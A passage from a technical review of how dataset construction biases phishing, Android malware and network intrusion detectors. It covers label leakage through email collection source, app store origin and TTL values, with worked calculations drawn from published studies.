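| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on the data | 93.5% | 78.6% | 41.5% | 3.9% |

The detectors do not get worse from left to right. Dalton and colleagues give the relation between precision, the base rate $r$, the share of phishing caught $R$ and the false-positive rate FPR:

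$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + \text{FPR}\,(1-r)}.$$

Solving it for the linear model gives a false-positive rate of about 3.3% in the first column and 3.0% in the last. The detector wrongly flags roughly the same share of benign pages throughout, but at a base rate of 0.05% there are about 2,000 benign pages for every phishing page.

These tests correct the exaggerated precision that comes from near-equal classes, but they do not fix label bias, because making attacks rarer leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Only the new sources of benign pages could reduce that bias. Dalton and colleagues report address statistics about length, so someone would still have to count HTTPS by label to see whether the empty cell in PhiUSIIL has been filled. The question of domain age also remains open. They left it out because looking it up takes too long for a detector that has to respond within a few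 hundred milliseconds.

To protect users' privacy, Dalton and colleagues removed the query string, the part of an address after a question mark, from benign addresses only. This may have created a new empty cell for benign addresses with query strings. If the phishing addresses still have theirs, a question mark alone identifies an address in the dataset as phishing, although legitimate sites often use query strings. Developers can avoid this by removing query strings from both classes before training.

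## Phishing detectors moved from one dataset to another

A detector that has learned how one team collected its data should do worse on another team's data. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) tested this with two public datasets of phishing and legitimate web addresses. They kept the 20 features that the datasets share and trained a model on each dataset using gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The two models were 92% and 93% accurate on held-back addresses from their own datasets, but 51% and 59% accurate on each other's, where random guessing would score 50%.

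The models had learned relationships between features and labels that did not hold in the other dataset. Missing inputs can't explain the drop, because both datasets contain all 20 features.

### Features that change direction

Mia and colleagues used SHAP to look for these relationships. A long domain name or many slashes in the address raised the predicted probability of phishing in one dataset and lowered it in the other.

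The result for slashes also depends on which features the model has. The sign differs between the two models when each uses all the features of its own dataset, and it also differs in the cross-dataset tests. But when the models use only the 20 shared features, many slashes count toward phishing in both.

The choice of legitimate addresses could cause a reversal like this. The number of slashes in an address depends mostly on its path, and path length appears to correlate with phishing in opposite directions in PhiUSIIL and PhreshPhish.

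The shared features have similar averages in the two datasets, which might suggest that a model could move safely from one to the other. But an average describes one feature at a time, and a model combines them. Suppose that in two invented datasets, A and B, half the addresses are phishing. In both, 60% of phishing addresses and 40% of legitimate ones have a long domain, and 80% of phishing addresses and 20% of legitimate ones have many slashes. In A, the two features are unrelated within each class. In B, they are related as follows:

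| Share with a long domain in B | Phishing | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses with many slashes | 70% | 80% |
| Addresses with few slashes | 20% | 30% |
| All addresses | 60% | 40% |

Long domains are more common among phishing addresses overall, but less common among phishing addresses than among legitimate ones with the same slash count. A logistic regression on both features therefore gives a long domain a positive coefficient in A and a negative one in B:

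$$\ln\frac{0.6\times 0.6}{0.4\times 0.4} \approx +0.81, \qquad \ln\frac{0.7\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.8} \approx -0.54.$$

Half of all addresses have a long domain, so the formula for a binary attribute gives domain length a SHAP score of +0.41 in A and −0.27 in B. Both scores are correct for their models, and the averages are identical even within each class.

In this example, both models are 80% accurate on both datasets because the slash count determines every prediction. A change of sign therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a detector will lose. Measuring that loss requires testing the detector on the other dataset, as Mia and colleagues did.

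They also merged the two datasets and trained a model that was 91% accurate. Its test addresses came from the same two sources as its training addresses, so this does not show that the model would work on a third. A flexible model can do well on merged data by matching each address to the source it resembles and applying that source's patterns. The result does show that one model can use the 20 features to learn both sets of patterns with little loss of accuracy. Tests on a separate source are still uncommon. Yi, Omotosho and Balogun (2026) report in *Phishing URL detection and interpretability with machine learning* that most existing work tests on only one dataset.

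### Email collections with only one label

Phishing emails are harder to collect than phishing addresses, and legitimate emails are harder still, because few people want to publish their inboxes. Researchers therefore reuse a few public collections. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) lists ten of them. The Nazario Phishing Corpus and the Nigerian Fraud collection contain only malicious mail. The Enron Corpus, which contains 517,401 messages from the American energy company, has no labels, and researchers often use it as a source of legitimate mail.

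Anyone who wants to train a detector on the Nazario or Nigerian Fraud emails has to find legitimate mail elsewhere. Champa, Rabbi and Zibran (2024), in *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection*, built two datasets this way. For Nazario-5, they took 1,565 phishing emails from 2015 to 2022 and added 300 legitimate emails from each of five collections released between 2002 and 2008. For Nigerian-5, they combined 3,331 fraud emails from 1998 to 2007 with 600 legitimate emails from each of the same five. (Their text swaps the 300 and the 600, but their totals fit this reading.)

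AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, scored 100% on both datasets. The source of an email completely determines its label in both, so a model that recognized the sources would also score 100% without learning anything about phishing. Champa and colleagues instead take AdaBoost's score as a sign of the datasets' quality. The models also received the date field, and in Nazario-5 a rule that flags everything sent after 2010 would make no errors if the dates are correct. The date is much less useful in Nigerian-5, where the phishing and legitimate emails come from overlapping periods.

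Other researchers pool more collections. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) combines six into 82,255 emails and splits them at random into training and test sets. The counts that Champa and colleagues give for cleaned versions of the same six collections add up to nearly the same total:

| Collection | Malicious | Legitimate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS 2008 | 21,842 | 17,312 | 55.8% |
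| Enron, labeled version | 13,976 | 15,791 | 47.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 1,718 | 4,091 | 29.6% |
| Ling-Spam | 458 | 2,401 | 16.0% |
| Nigerian Fraud | 3,331 | 0 | 100% |
| Nazario | 1,565 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 42,890 | 39,595 | 52.0% |

Guessing the more common label in each email's collection would be right for 59.4% of these emails, compared with 52.0% for always guessing "malicious". Pooling therefore makes the source much less informative about the label than it is in Nazario-5. Most of the remaining risk lies within the larger collections, where legitimate and malicious mail may differ in ways largely unrelated to phishing.

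### Employer, date, language and claimed nationality

The link between employer and label has the most direct evidence. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on 53,973 emails from three datasets, including the labeled version of Enron. It was 95.4% accurate on a random test set. Its strongest signs of legitimate mail included "enron" (coefficient −5.42), "vince" (−4.87) and "houston" (−3.41), the city where Enron had its headquarters. For comparison, "meeting" had a coefficient of −3.12.

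The model multiplies each coefficient by the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the email and rare in the dataset. If "enron" has a value of 0.2 in an email, it lowers the log-odds of phishing by 1.08, which divides the odds by about three. An attacker could add the word to get this reduction, which an honest employee of another company would not get. Chakravorty and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest filtering out such words.

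The strongest sign of phishing was "http", with a coefficient of 7.12, even though a rule was meant to delete web addresses from the text. Emails in the labeled Enron collection often have spaces around punctuation marks, so the rule may have missed some addresses. If so, the coefficient partly reflects the formatting of that collection.

Even in a large dataset, most of the legitimate emails can come from Enron. Mendes and colleagues warn that an earlier detector with 99.97% accuracy might be biased because its developers took 94% of their legitimate emails (517,401 of about 550,000) from Enron.

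The evidence for dates is less specific. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) found that their email detectors relied partly on date tokens, along with words that mark a collection, web-domain terms and email headers. They inspected the most influential features and masked suspicious ones to see how the models responded. Their findings support a link between date and label in the collections they used. The years of Nazario-5's sources suggest that the date separates its classes perfectly, but Champa and colleagues did not test a model on the date alone.

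The link with language is also an inference. Most popular collections contain only English, but large archives of unwanted mail include other languages. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) started from such an archive and found 1,376,704 emails in English and 662,705 in other languages, mainly Russian and Japanese. If a developer paired that archive with an equal number of legitimate emails, all in English, a rule that flags every email in another language would catch 32.5% of the unwanted mail with no false positives, for an overall accuracy of 66%. As with HTTPS in PhiUSIIL, the dataset would contain no legitimate examples that could reveal the false positives the rule would produce elsewhere.

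That study avoided this by keeping only English mail, and so did Champa and colleagues. This removes the correlation from the data but doesn't show how the detector will treat legitimate mail in other languages.

The inference about claimed nationality rests on the Nigerian Fraud collection, which contains advance-fee letters promising a large sum in return for a smaller payment. The writers often pose as officials, bankers or heirs in Nigeria or another African country, and their real nationality is usually unknown. Because real fraudsters make these claims, some correlation between claimed nationality and the fraud label would exist in any representative sample. But the legitimate mail comes largely from an American company, a linguistics mailing list and people who tested spam filters, and it probably includes few emails from Nigeria. A detector trained on this mixture could learn to treat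 the country's name as a sign of fraud. Counting country names by label would measure the link, but Mendes and colleagues, whose corpus includes the collection, do not report such a count.

Mendes and colleagues merged the Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and three TREC collections into a corpus of 135,894 emails. The corpus would make an audit easier because it keeps each email's source, date, language and sender domain. An auditor could compare base rates within each field, or hold back one source for testing. Mendes and colleagues tested their own models only on a random split.

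### Tests on an unseen email collection

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan did hold back whole collections for testing. They used the six collections in the table above and two simple models, logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier. Both models give each word a weight, but they choose the weights differently. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan trained on single collections and tested on others, then trained on five and tested on the sixth.

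They report results as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of phishing caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When models were trained on one collection, F1 scores varied widely between pairs of training and test collections. Training on five collections gave scores from 0.82 to 0.90 for logistic regression and from 0.76 to 0.89 for the support vector classifier, so more varied training data helped. This result is better evidence of transfer than the merged result for web addresses because the test collection was new to the model.

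F1 scores from different collections are hard to compare, however, because they depend on the base rate. A rule that flags every email has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $r$, so its F1 score is $2r/(1+r)$. This is less than 0.3 for Ling-Spam and 1 for a collection that contains only phishing. A score of 0.82 on Ling-Spam would be a large improvement over flagging everything. The same score on the Nazario emails alone would mean that the detector missed about 30% of them, and would give no information about false positives.

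Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also trained models to identify the collection an email came from. Logistic regression was right 97.2% of the time and the support vector classifier 98.1%. This doesn't prove that a phishing detector uses the same clues, because linguists and energy traders also write about different subjects. The masking experiment tested this more directly and indicated that the detectors partly relied on those clues.

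Finally, they varied the share of phishing in the training and test data. Models trained on mostly phishing kept a high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall fell sharply when the number of alerts was limited, as it is when analysts can check only so many emails. Models trained on little phishing became too cautious when phishing was common. They had high precision but missed much more of the phishing, and their probabilities were less accurate.

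The base-rate term from Bayes' rule explains part of this. A model trained on equal classes and used where 1% of mail is phishing starts with log-odds that are too high by ln 99, or about 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 from every log-odds score can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't change the order of the emails, so it doesn't help a detector that must pick the most suspicious ones. A limit on alerts can also reduce recall. If 5% of mail is phishing and analysts can check only 1% of all mail, even a perfect ranking catches only a fifth of the phishing emails.

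### Near-perfect benchmarks

Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, argue that near-perfect scores on the usual email datasets are weak evidence of how well anyone can detect phishing today. They narrowed 562 search results on phishing email detection to 100 papers, read those in full, and found that most relied on the same few collections. These collections are in English, and all except Nazario's contain mostly mail from before 2010. Some also label ordinary spam as phishing, so "malicious" means different things in different datasets. This may explain some of the accuracy that detectors lose when they are moved from one collection to another.

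They then trained six kinds of model on each of eight datasets and tested every model on all eight. Models usually scored above 0.9 on the dataset they were trained on. Logistic regression trained on CEAS 2008 scored 0.98 on that dataset and between 0.27 and 0.68 on the other seven.

One training set shows why the flag-everything rule is a useful comparison. Chataut, a dataset released in 2024, is 80% phishing. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, scored 1.00 on it. On five of the other datasets, its scores were almost exactly those of a rule that flags every email:

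| Tested on | Share phishing | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of random forest trained on Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS 2008 | 56% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Enron | 47% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TREC | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SpamAssassin | 29% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ling-Spam | 16% | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The model was probably labeling nearly all unfamiliar mail as phishing. Its score of 0.72 may therefore reflect almost no ability to tell phishing from legitimate mail, even though it looks like partial success.

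Pajola and colleagues also trained on seven datasets at a time and tested on the eighth. DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, scored from 0.46 to 1.00. Enron and Ling-Spam each appear twice among the eight datasets in different versions, so when one version was left out, the other was still in the training data. Some of the high scores therefore do not test transfer to a new dataset.

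A harder test used emails written by GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI. The model invented companies and employees, then wrote five legitimate and five phishing emails to each employee. This design removes several of the correlations above, because both classes come from the same year and generator and address the same people at the same employers. But the model received different instructions for each class, so the emails may contain other clues to the label.

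On the English part of this dataset, which is 52% phishing, no detector trained on all eight older datasets scored above 0.75. Labeling everything as phishing scores 0.69, so most of what these detectors had learned was of little use. Of 14 large language models given instructions but no training examples, 12 scored at least 0.8, and the best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached about 0.95. These models did not have to learn from the older datasets. They may also be better at recognizing phishing written by another language model, so their scores may not carry over to real attacks.

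*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* caps the number of emails from each source so that no collection's vocabulary dominates. The cap reduces a source's weight, but a source whose emails are all malicious is still linked to the malicious label. The paper also holds back 369 real phishing emails as a further test of recall. These emails come from the same collections as the training emails. They also include no legitimate mail, so they can't reveal false positives.

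### Few tests by language, and none by nationality

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare a phishing detector's errors across languages, and none appear to compare them by the sender's nationality. The dataset of Pajola and colleagues includes Italian and German, but they tested their detectors only on the English part.

The clearest comparison comes from Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They translated the same emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and asked three language models to classify them. These are the false-positive rates on 170 legitimate emails per language:

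| Model | English | Average of the three translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms rose from about 4 to about 41. Differences in subject or sender can't explain the rise, because the emails have the same content in every language. Machine translation might explain it, since it can produce awkward text, and two of the study's three prompts list grammatical errors or irregularities among the signs of phishing. Emails written by native speakers of Bangla might trigger fewer false alarms. The test included only nine phishing emails in each language, too few to show whether the models also miss more phishing in these languages.

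*PhishLang* (2024) reports 118 undetected phishing sites in languages other than English, including 57 in Japanese and 36 in Spanish. It does not report how many sites in each language the detector examined, so readers cannot calculate miss rates from these counts.

Researchers have studied bias against non-native English speakers more in detectors of machine-written text than in phishing detectors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites two such studies. The first, from 2023, found that these detectors systematically attribute non-native speakers' English texts to machines, and the second, a 2026 study of sixteen systems, found the same tendency for essays by learners of English. A similar test of phishing detectors would need legitimate emails from senders of known language background or nationality, but the popular collections record neither.

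## Android malware and the store an app came from

The app store an Android app came from can reveal its label in a malware dataset, just as the source of a message can in a collection of phishing emails. Most benign apps in these datasets come from Google Play, the official store, while many malicious ones come from stores in China. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Beyond Google Play* that users in China cannot get apps from Google Play, so many independent stores compete there. A detector that learns to recognize apps made for those stores will appear to detect malware well.

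### Where the apps and labels come from

Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection run from the University of Luxembourg. To build it, Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues (*AndroZoo*, 2016) wrote a separate program for each store that downloads the free apps it finds there. They then sent every app to VirusTotal and recorded how many antivirus engines flagged it. AndroZoo now holds 27.4 million app files, some of which are versions of the same app.

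The catalog, AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs*, has one row per file, with the number of antivirus engines that flagged the file and the stores where the team saw it. It has no column for whether an app is malicious, so researchers choose a cutoff. They commonly count an app as benign if no engine flags it and as malicious if enough engines do, and they drop everything in between.

The number of detections overstates the number of independent judgments. In *MalDICT*, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) found that 11 antivirus products in their data rely to some degree on the same engine, BitDefender, so ten detections could largely repeat one company's verdict.

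### How an innocent rule ties the store to the label

Suppose a researcher in 2016 wanted 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious apps from AndroZoo and picked them without considering which store they came from. Allix and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the result for the three largest stores, Google Play and the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina.

1. The researcher calls an app benign if no engine flags it and malicious if at least ten do. In Google Play, 78% of apps had no detections and 1% had ten or more. The figures were 25% and 33% for Anzhi, and 50% and 17% for AppChina.
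2. Multiplying these shares by the size of each store gives the number of apps that qualify:

| Store | All apps | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 1,899,883 | 1,482,000 | 19,000 |
| Anzhi | 605,646 | 151,000 | 200,000 |
| AppChina | 577,662 | 289,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 3,083,191 | 1,922,000 | 317,000 |

3. The researcher pools the stores. Google Play now supplies 77% of the benign apps, and the two Chinese stores supply 94% of the malicious ones.
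4. The researcher draws 10,000 apps at random from each pool. About 7,700 of the benign apps come from Google Play and about 9,400 of the malicious apps come from China.

A single-attribute rule that calls every Chinese app malicious would be right for about 86% of this sample, though the researcher balanced the classes and drew the apps at random. In the full pools, the odds ratio is about 53. (Because the 1% for Google Play is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 35 to 105.)

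Part of this correlation reflects a real difference between the stores. Allix and colleagues note that Anzhi screened apps less strictly than Google Play. But about 60% of the Chinese apps in the two pools are benign, and the store indicates how an app was distributed rather than what it does. The same file can appear in several stores and is equally harmful in each.

If a single detection were enough to call an app malicious, the Chinese stores would supply 64% of the malicious apps instead of 94%. Requiring more detections to make the labels more reliable therefore also strengthens the link between store and label.

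Arp and colleagues measured the same effect in *Dos and Don'ts*, when AndroZoo had grown to more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. Roughly 80% of all the apps came from Google Play, but about 70% of those with at least ten detections came from Chinese stores. This is lower than the 94% above partly because their count covers every source, including VirusShare, a collection of malware samples.

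### The DREBIN dataset

Arp and colleagues found a similar bias in DREBIN, an older dataset that researchers still use widely. The 2025 survey *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* counts 39 papers that use DREBIN, more than any other dataset, and 14 that use AndroZoo.

The dataset takes its name from a detector, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Drebin*. They collected 131,611 apps between 2010 and 2012:

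| Source | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 96,150 | 73.1% |
| Chinese stores | 19,545 | 14.9% |
| Russian stores | 2,810 | 2.1% |
| Other websites, malware forums and security blogs | 13,106 | 10.0% |

In the Drebin dataset, an app counts as malicious if at least two of ten chosen antivirus scanners flagged it. The dataset excludes adware because it is hard to classify as either harmful or harmless. It contains 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps.

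The paper has no breakdown of sources by label, so nobody can draw up an attribute-label table from it. However, about 35,000 apps came from outside Google Play, so most of those must be benign even if all 5,560 malicious apps were among them. Knowing only whether an app came from Google Play therefore cannot improve accuracy over labelling every app benign. The store could still help a model that combines it with other features.

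### Changing the source of the malware

To see how much the store matters, Arp and colleagues built two datasets from AndroZoo with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first also had 1,000 malicious apps from Anzhi and AppChina, while the second had 1,000 from Google Play. Each malicious app had been flagged by at least ten scanners.

The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with the features of the DREBIN detector and once with a set called OPSEQS. DREBIN features are text strings from an app's code and settings, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. OPSEQS features describe sequences of low-level instructions in the code. Neither set includes the name of the store an app came from.

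| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.695 |

The last measure is the phi coefficient between predictions and labels. In relative terms, recall fell by 12.2% with the DREBIN features and 16.9% with OPSEQS, while accuracy fell by only 1.4% and 2.5%.

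Accuracy hides the loss because only one app in eleven is malicious. If FPR is the false-positive rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{11}\,\text{recall} + \tfrac{10}{11}\,(1-\text{FPR}).$$

With the DREBIN features, recall fell by 0.118, which lowered accuracy by only 0.118/11, or about 0.011. The precision figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.3% to 0.6%, which accounts for the remaining 0.003 of the drop in accuracy.

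Scaled to all 11,000 apps, the number of malicious apps that the DREBIN model misses rises from 36 to 154, and the number of false alarms rises from about 32 to 64. Total errors more than triple, yet accuracy still rounds to 98%. A model that called every app benign would be 90.9% accurate.

### What the Google Play address shows

Arp and colleagues also looked at the model's weights and found that the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app.

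Because the model is linear, the address lowers the score of every app that contains it by the same amount. The address is a proxy for the store an app came from. A developer on Google Play may link to the app's own page there, for example to ask for a rating, but an app made for users who can't reach Google Play has little reason to include such a link. The address provides almost no information about whether an app steals data or sends expensive text messages. Arp and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to identify where apps came from.

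An attacker could exploit this by adding the address to the code without using it. The original DREBIN detector's explanations would not reveal the problem either. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues designed them to list the features that push an app most strongly toward "malicious", so a feature that makes apps look benign does not appear.

The address cannot explain the whole drop in recall, because recall fell further for OPSEQS, which contains no web addresses. Either the instructions also differ by store, or something besides the store changed between the two datasets.

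### Is the store really responsible?

Arp and colleagues kept the benign apps the same but replaced all the malware, so the store was not the only thing that changed. The malware from Chinese stores may belong to different families (groups of malicious apps with related code), and one set may contain many near copies of the same app. Malware in Google Play has also passed Google's screening, so it may be better disguised. If so, even a detector that ignored the store would catch less of it.

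Telling these explanations apart requires benign apps from Chinese stores. If the detector still catches Chinese malware easily when the benign apps are also Chinese, the malware itself is easy to recognize. If the detector's performance drops, it had been relying on differences between the stores.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran this comparison with Google Play on one side and all of AndroZoo's other sources together on the other. They combined benign and malicious apps in all four ways and tested five detectors. DREBIN is linear, MalScan uses a random forest, and the other three use neural networks. Each training set had 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious apps, and each test set had 4,500 and 500. These are the F1 scores when the training and test apps came from the same combination of sources:

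| Benign apps from | Malware from | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Other stores | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| Other stores | Other stores | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.524 | 0.813 |
| Other stores | Google Play | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.626 | 0.910 |

In the first two rows, the malware comes from the same sources, but F1 is 0.15 to 0.33 lower when the benign apps also come from those sources. Easily detected malware can't explain this drop. The last two rows show the same effect in the other direction, but it is smaller, and only 0.01 for MalScan.

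The first and third rows repeat the comparison that Arp and colleagues made. Four detectors again do worse with malware from Google Play, but MalScan does slightly better. The result therefore depends on the detector, as one would expect if the comparison mixes the effect of the store with differences between the two sets of malware.

Chow and colleagues then trained the detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other stores, and tested them on the opposite pairing, benign apps from other stores and malware from Google Play. DREBIN's F1 score fell from 0.899 to 0.082, and the other four detectors scored between 0.061 and 0.080. Flagging every app in this test set as malware would score 0.18, which is higher than any of the five detectors scored.

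The scores fell this far partly because the apps were unfamiliar. Detectors trained only on Google Play apps scored between 0.23 and 0.30 on apps from other stores, even though they could not have learned to predict the label from the store, since all their training apps came from the same one. But the detectors tested in the reversal scored much lower still, which is strong evidence that they had been using the store to predict the label.

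The "other stores" group mixes several stores, so its benign and malicious apps may still come from different ones. Chow and colleagues also did not match the malware by family or date. Matching by date would be difficult because the date stored inside an app file is often useless. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *AndroZoo: A Retrospective with a Glimpse into the Future*, report that about 8.7 million files are dated 1980. They have added reliable upload dates, but only for apps from Google Play. They also report that Anzhi has closed. As AndroZoo keeps adding apps from Google Play, an app's store will increasingly indicate its age as well.

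### Store shares in newer datasets

The problem also affects newer data. Chow and colleagues compared APIGraph and Transcendent, two datasets that recent security papers use. Both have about one malicious app for every nine benign ones and follow earlier advice on avoiding bias, but the same detectors consistently score higher on APIGraph.

The shares of apps seen in Google Play suggest one reason. A rule that flags every app not seen there would do very well on APIGraph and poorly on Transcendent:

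| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Benign apps seen in Google Play | 99.99% | 95.33% |
| Malicious apps seen in Google Play | 10.13% | 49.29% |
| F1 of the store rule | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Average F1 of DREBIN | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Average F1 of HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The store rule's F1 scores follow from the shares and the class sizes. For Transcendent, the rule correctly flags 50.71% of 26,387 malicious apps (about 13,400) and wrongly flags 4.67% of 232,843 benign ones (about 10,900), so its precision is 0.55 and its recall is 0.51.

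On APIGraph, this rule would beat HCC, the best of the five detectors, without looking at the app's code. The comparison is approximate because the rule's score covers all years, while the detectors had to classify apps from the year after their training data. The store records are also incomplete. According to AndroZoo, a store may be missing from an app's row only because the team did not see the app there.

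The datasets also differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that the detectors rely on the store. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 engines flag it, while Transcendent requires 4. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a cutoff of 2, HCC's average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the full test period. Malware that many engines recognize is probably also easier for a new detector to recognize.

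Cutoffs also determine which apps researchers leave out. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) notes that earlier studies had ignored the bias from dropping apps that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. According to Chow and colleagues, a cutoff of 4 excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags. They recommend a cutoff of 2, which keeps more of the difficult cases but risks more wrong labels, especially if the two engines that flag an app share technology.

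Chow and colleagues reviewed 42 Android malware datasets and found that more than half combined apps from different sources. One of the newest, *LAMDA* (2025), follows Android malware over many years, and its developers present it as a foundation for testing how detectors' performance changes over time. Chow and colleagues say it contains more than a million apps and does not resolve the biases they identified.

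### Balancing the stores or keeping only one

The simplest remedy is to take both benign and malicious apps from a single store. Chow and colleagues built a new dataset, HYPERCUBE, using only Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. On three datasets built this way, DREBIN's average F1 was 0.43 and HCC's was 0.46, far below their scores on APIGraph and Transcendent. The three datasets also had a cutoff of 2, newer apps and better dates, so the drop can't be attributed to the store alone.

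With one store, the store can no longer predict the label, but the detector may not work anywhere else, as the low scores of Google Play detectors on other apps show. A second option is to include several stores and give each the same share of the benign apps as of the malicious ones. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on an even mixture of this kind and tested them on each group of stores separately:

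| Detector | Trained on | F1 on Google Play | F1 on other stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | The tested group only | 0.776 | 0.658 |
| DREBIN | Even mixture | 0.740 | 0.659 |
| DeepDrebin | The tested group only | 0.788 | 0.699 |
| DeepDrebin | Even mixture | 0.747 | 0.566 |
| HCC | The tested group only | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| HCC | Even mixture | 0.799 | 0.781 |

For DREBIN and HCC, one detector did almost as well on each group as a detector trained for that group alone, with the same total number of training apps. DeepDrebin lost much more on the other stores. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting results for each store separately because a single average could hide a loss like this.

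### Differences between regions

*Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (2025) found that the same Google Play app can differ depending on the country of download. Google Play delivers many apps as a base file plus smaller files for particular regions and languages. The base file is supposed to be identical everywhere, but the study found that it sometimes varies too. One country's version may include extra permissions or third-party code that could lead a detector to flag it, even if a researcher has labeled another country's version benign. In 2016, Allix and colleagues were downloading Google Play apps from machines in Luxembourg, France and Canada, so their copies may not match what users elsewhere received.

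These differences could affect how well a detector protects people in different places. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) notes that users in some regions rely more on alternative stores, and a dataset that represents the world as a whole may still be biased for them. It found little research on whether such bias contributes to differences in infection rates.

The published experiments do not measure the harm to honest developers either. The first dataset of Arp and colleagues contains no benign apps from Chinese stores, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector would wrongly flag them, the same problem PhiUSIIL has with legitimate HTTP addresses. Chow and colleagues did test on such apps, but the F1 scores they report for each combination of stores do not separate false alarms from missed malware. A false-positive rate for each store would show how much more often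 a detector flags harmless apps from Chinese stores than harmless apps from other stores.

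## Network intrusion: recognising the machine that sent the traffic

Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, can score well on a benchmark by recognising the machine that sent the traffic, much as malware detectors can by recognising the store an app came from. Benchmark designers usually run attacks from a few machines and generate normal traffic on others, so any field that distinguishes the machines also separates the classes. The sender's address is the obvious example, and many researchers delete it before training. Less obvious fields can also identify the machine, and deleting one of them may not help.

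### How an intrusion benchmark is made

Real traffic contains private data and is hard to label correctly, so researchers often generate traffic on a testbed, a small network of real or virtual machines. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which scripts make the machines interact and software records the packets and summarizes them as flows. A flow is one exchange between two machines, such as a browser's connection to a web server. Its record typically includes the two addresses, the two port numbers (which direct traffic to a particular program or service), the start and end times, and totals such as packet and byte counts.

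UNSW-NB15, which the University of New South Wales released in 2015, is one of the most widely used benchmarks. According to FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15*, a German research group's description of the dataset, a commercial traffic generator produced both the normal and the attack traffic, sending the former from two virtual servers and the latter from a third. The generator ran for 31 hours, at first with one attack per second and later with ten. The resulting dataset has 2,540,044 flow records with 49 features.

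The generator also listed its attacks, with their times, addresses and ports, and the dataset's creators used this list to label the flows. *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022) describes this as typical of intrusion benchmarks. Each machine keeps a fixed role, and the labels come from those roles and from precise records of when the attacks ran. Addresses and times predict the labels so well because they are part of the labelling rule.

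### How TTL identifies a machine

Every packet also carries a time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter that stops it from circulating forever if routers are misconfigured. The sender's operating system sets the starting value, and each router along the way subtracts one as it forwards the packet, a step called a hop. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives the common starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware.

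Suppose that in a testbed, a Linux machine attacks a server from two hops away, while a Windows machine sends it normal traffic from three hops away. The attacks arrive with a TTL of 64 − 2 = 62, and the normal traffic arrives with 128 − 3 = 125. These values stay fixed unless the machines or routes change. A rule that flags 62 and passes 125 would make no errors in the testbed. In a live network, it would flag every Linux user two hops away and miss an attacker who used Windows.

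The ten sample records that FKIE-CAD reproduces from UNSW-NB15 fit this pattern:

| | Six benign flows | Four attack flows |
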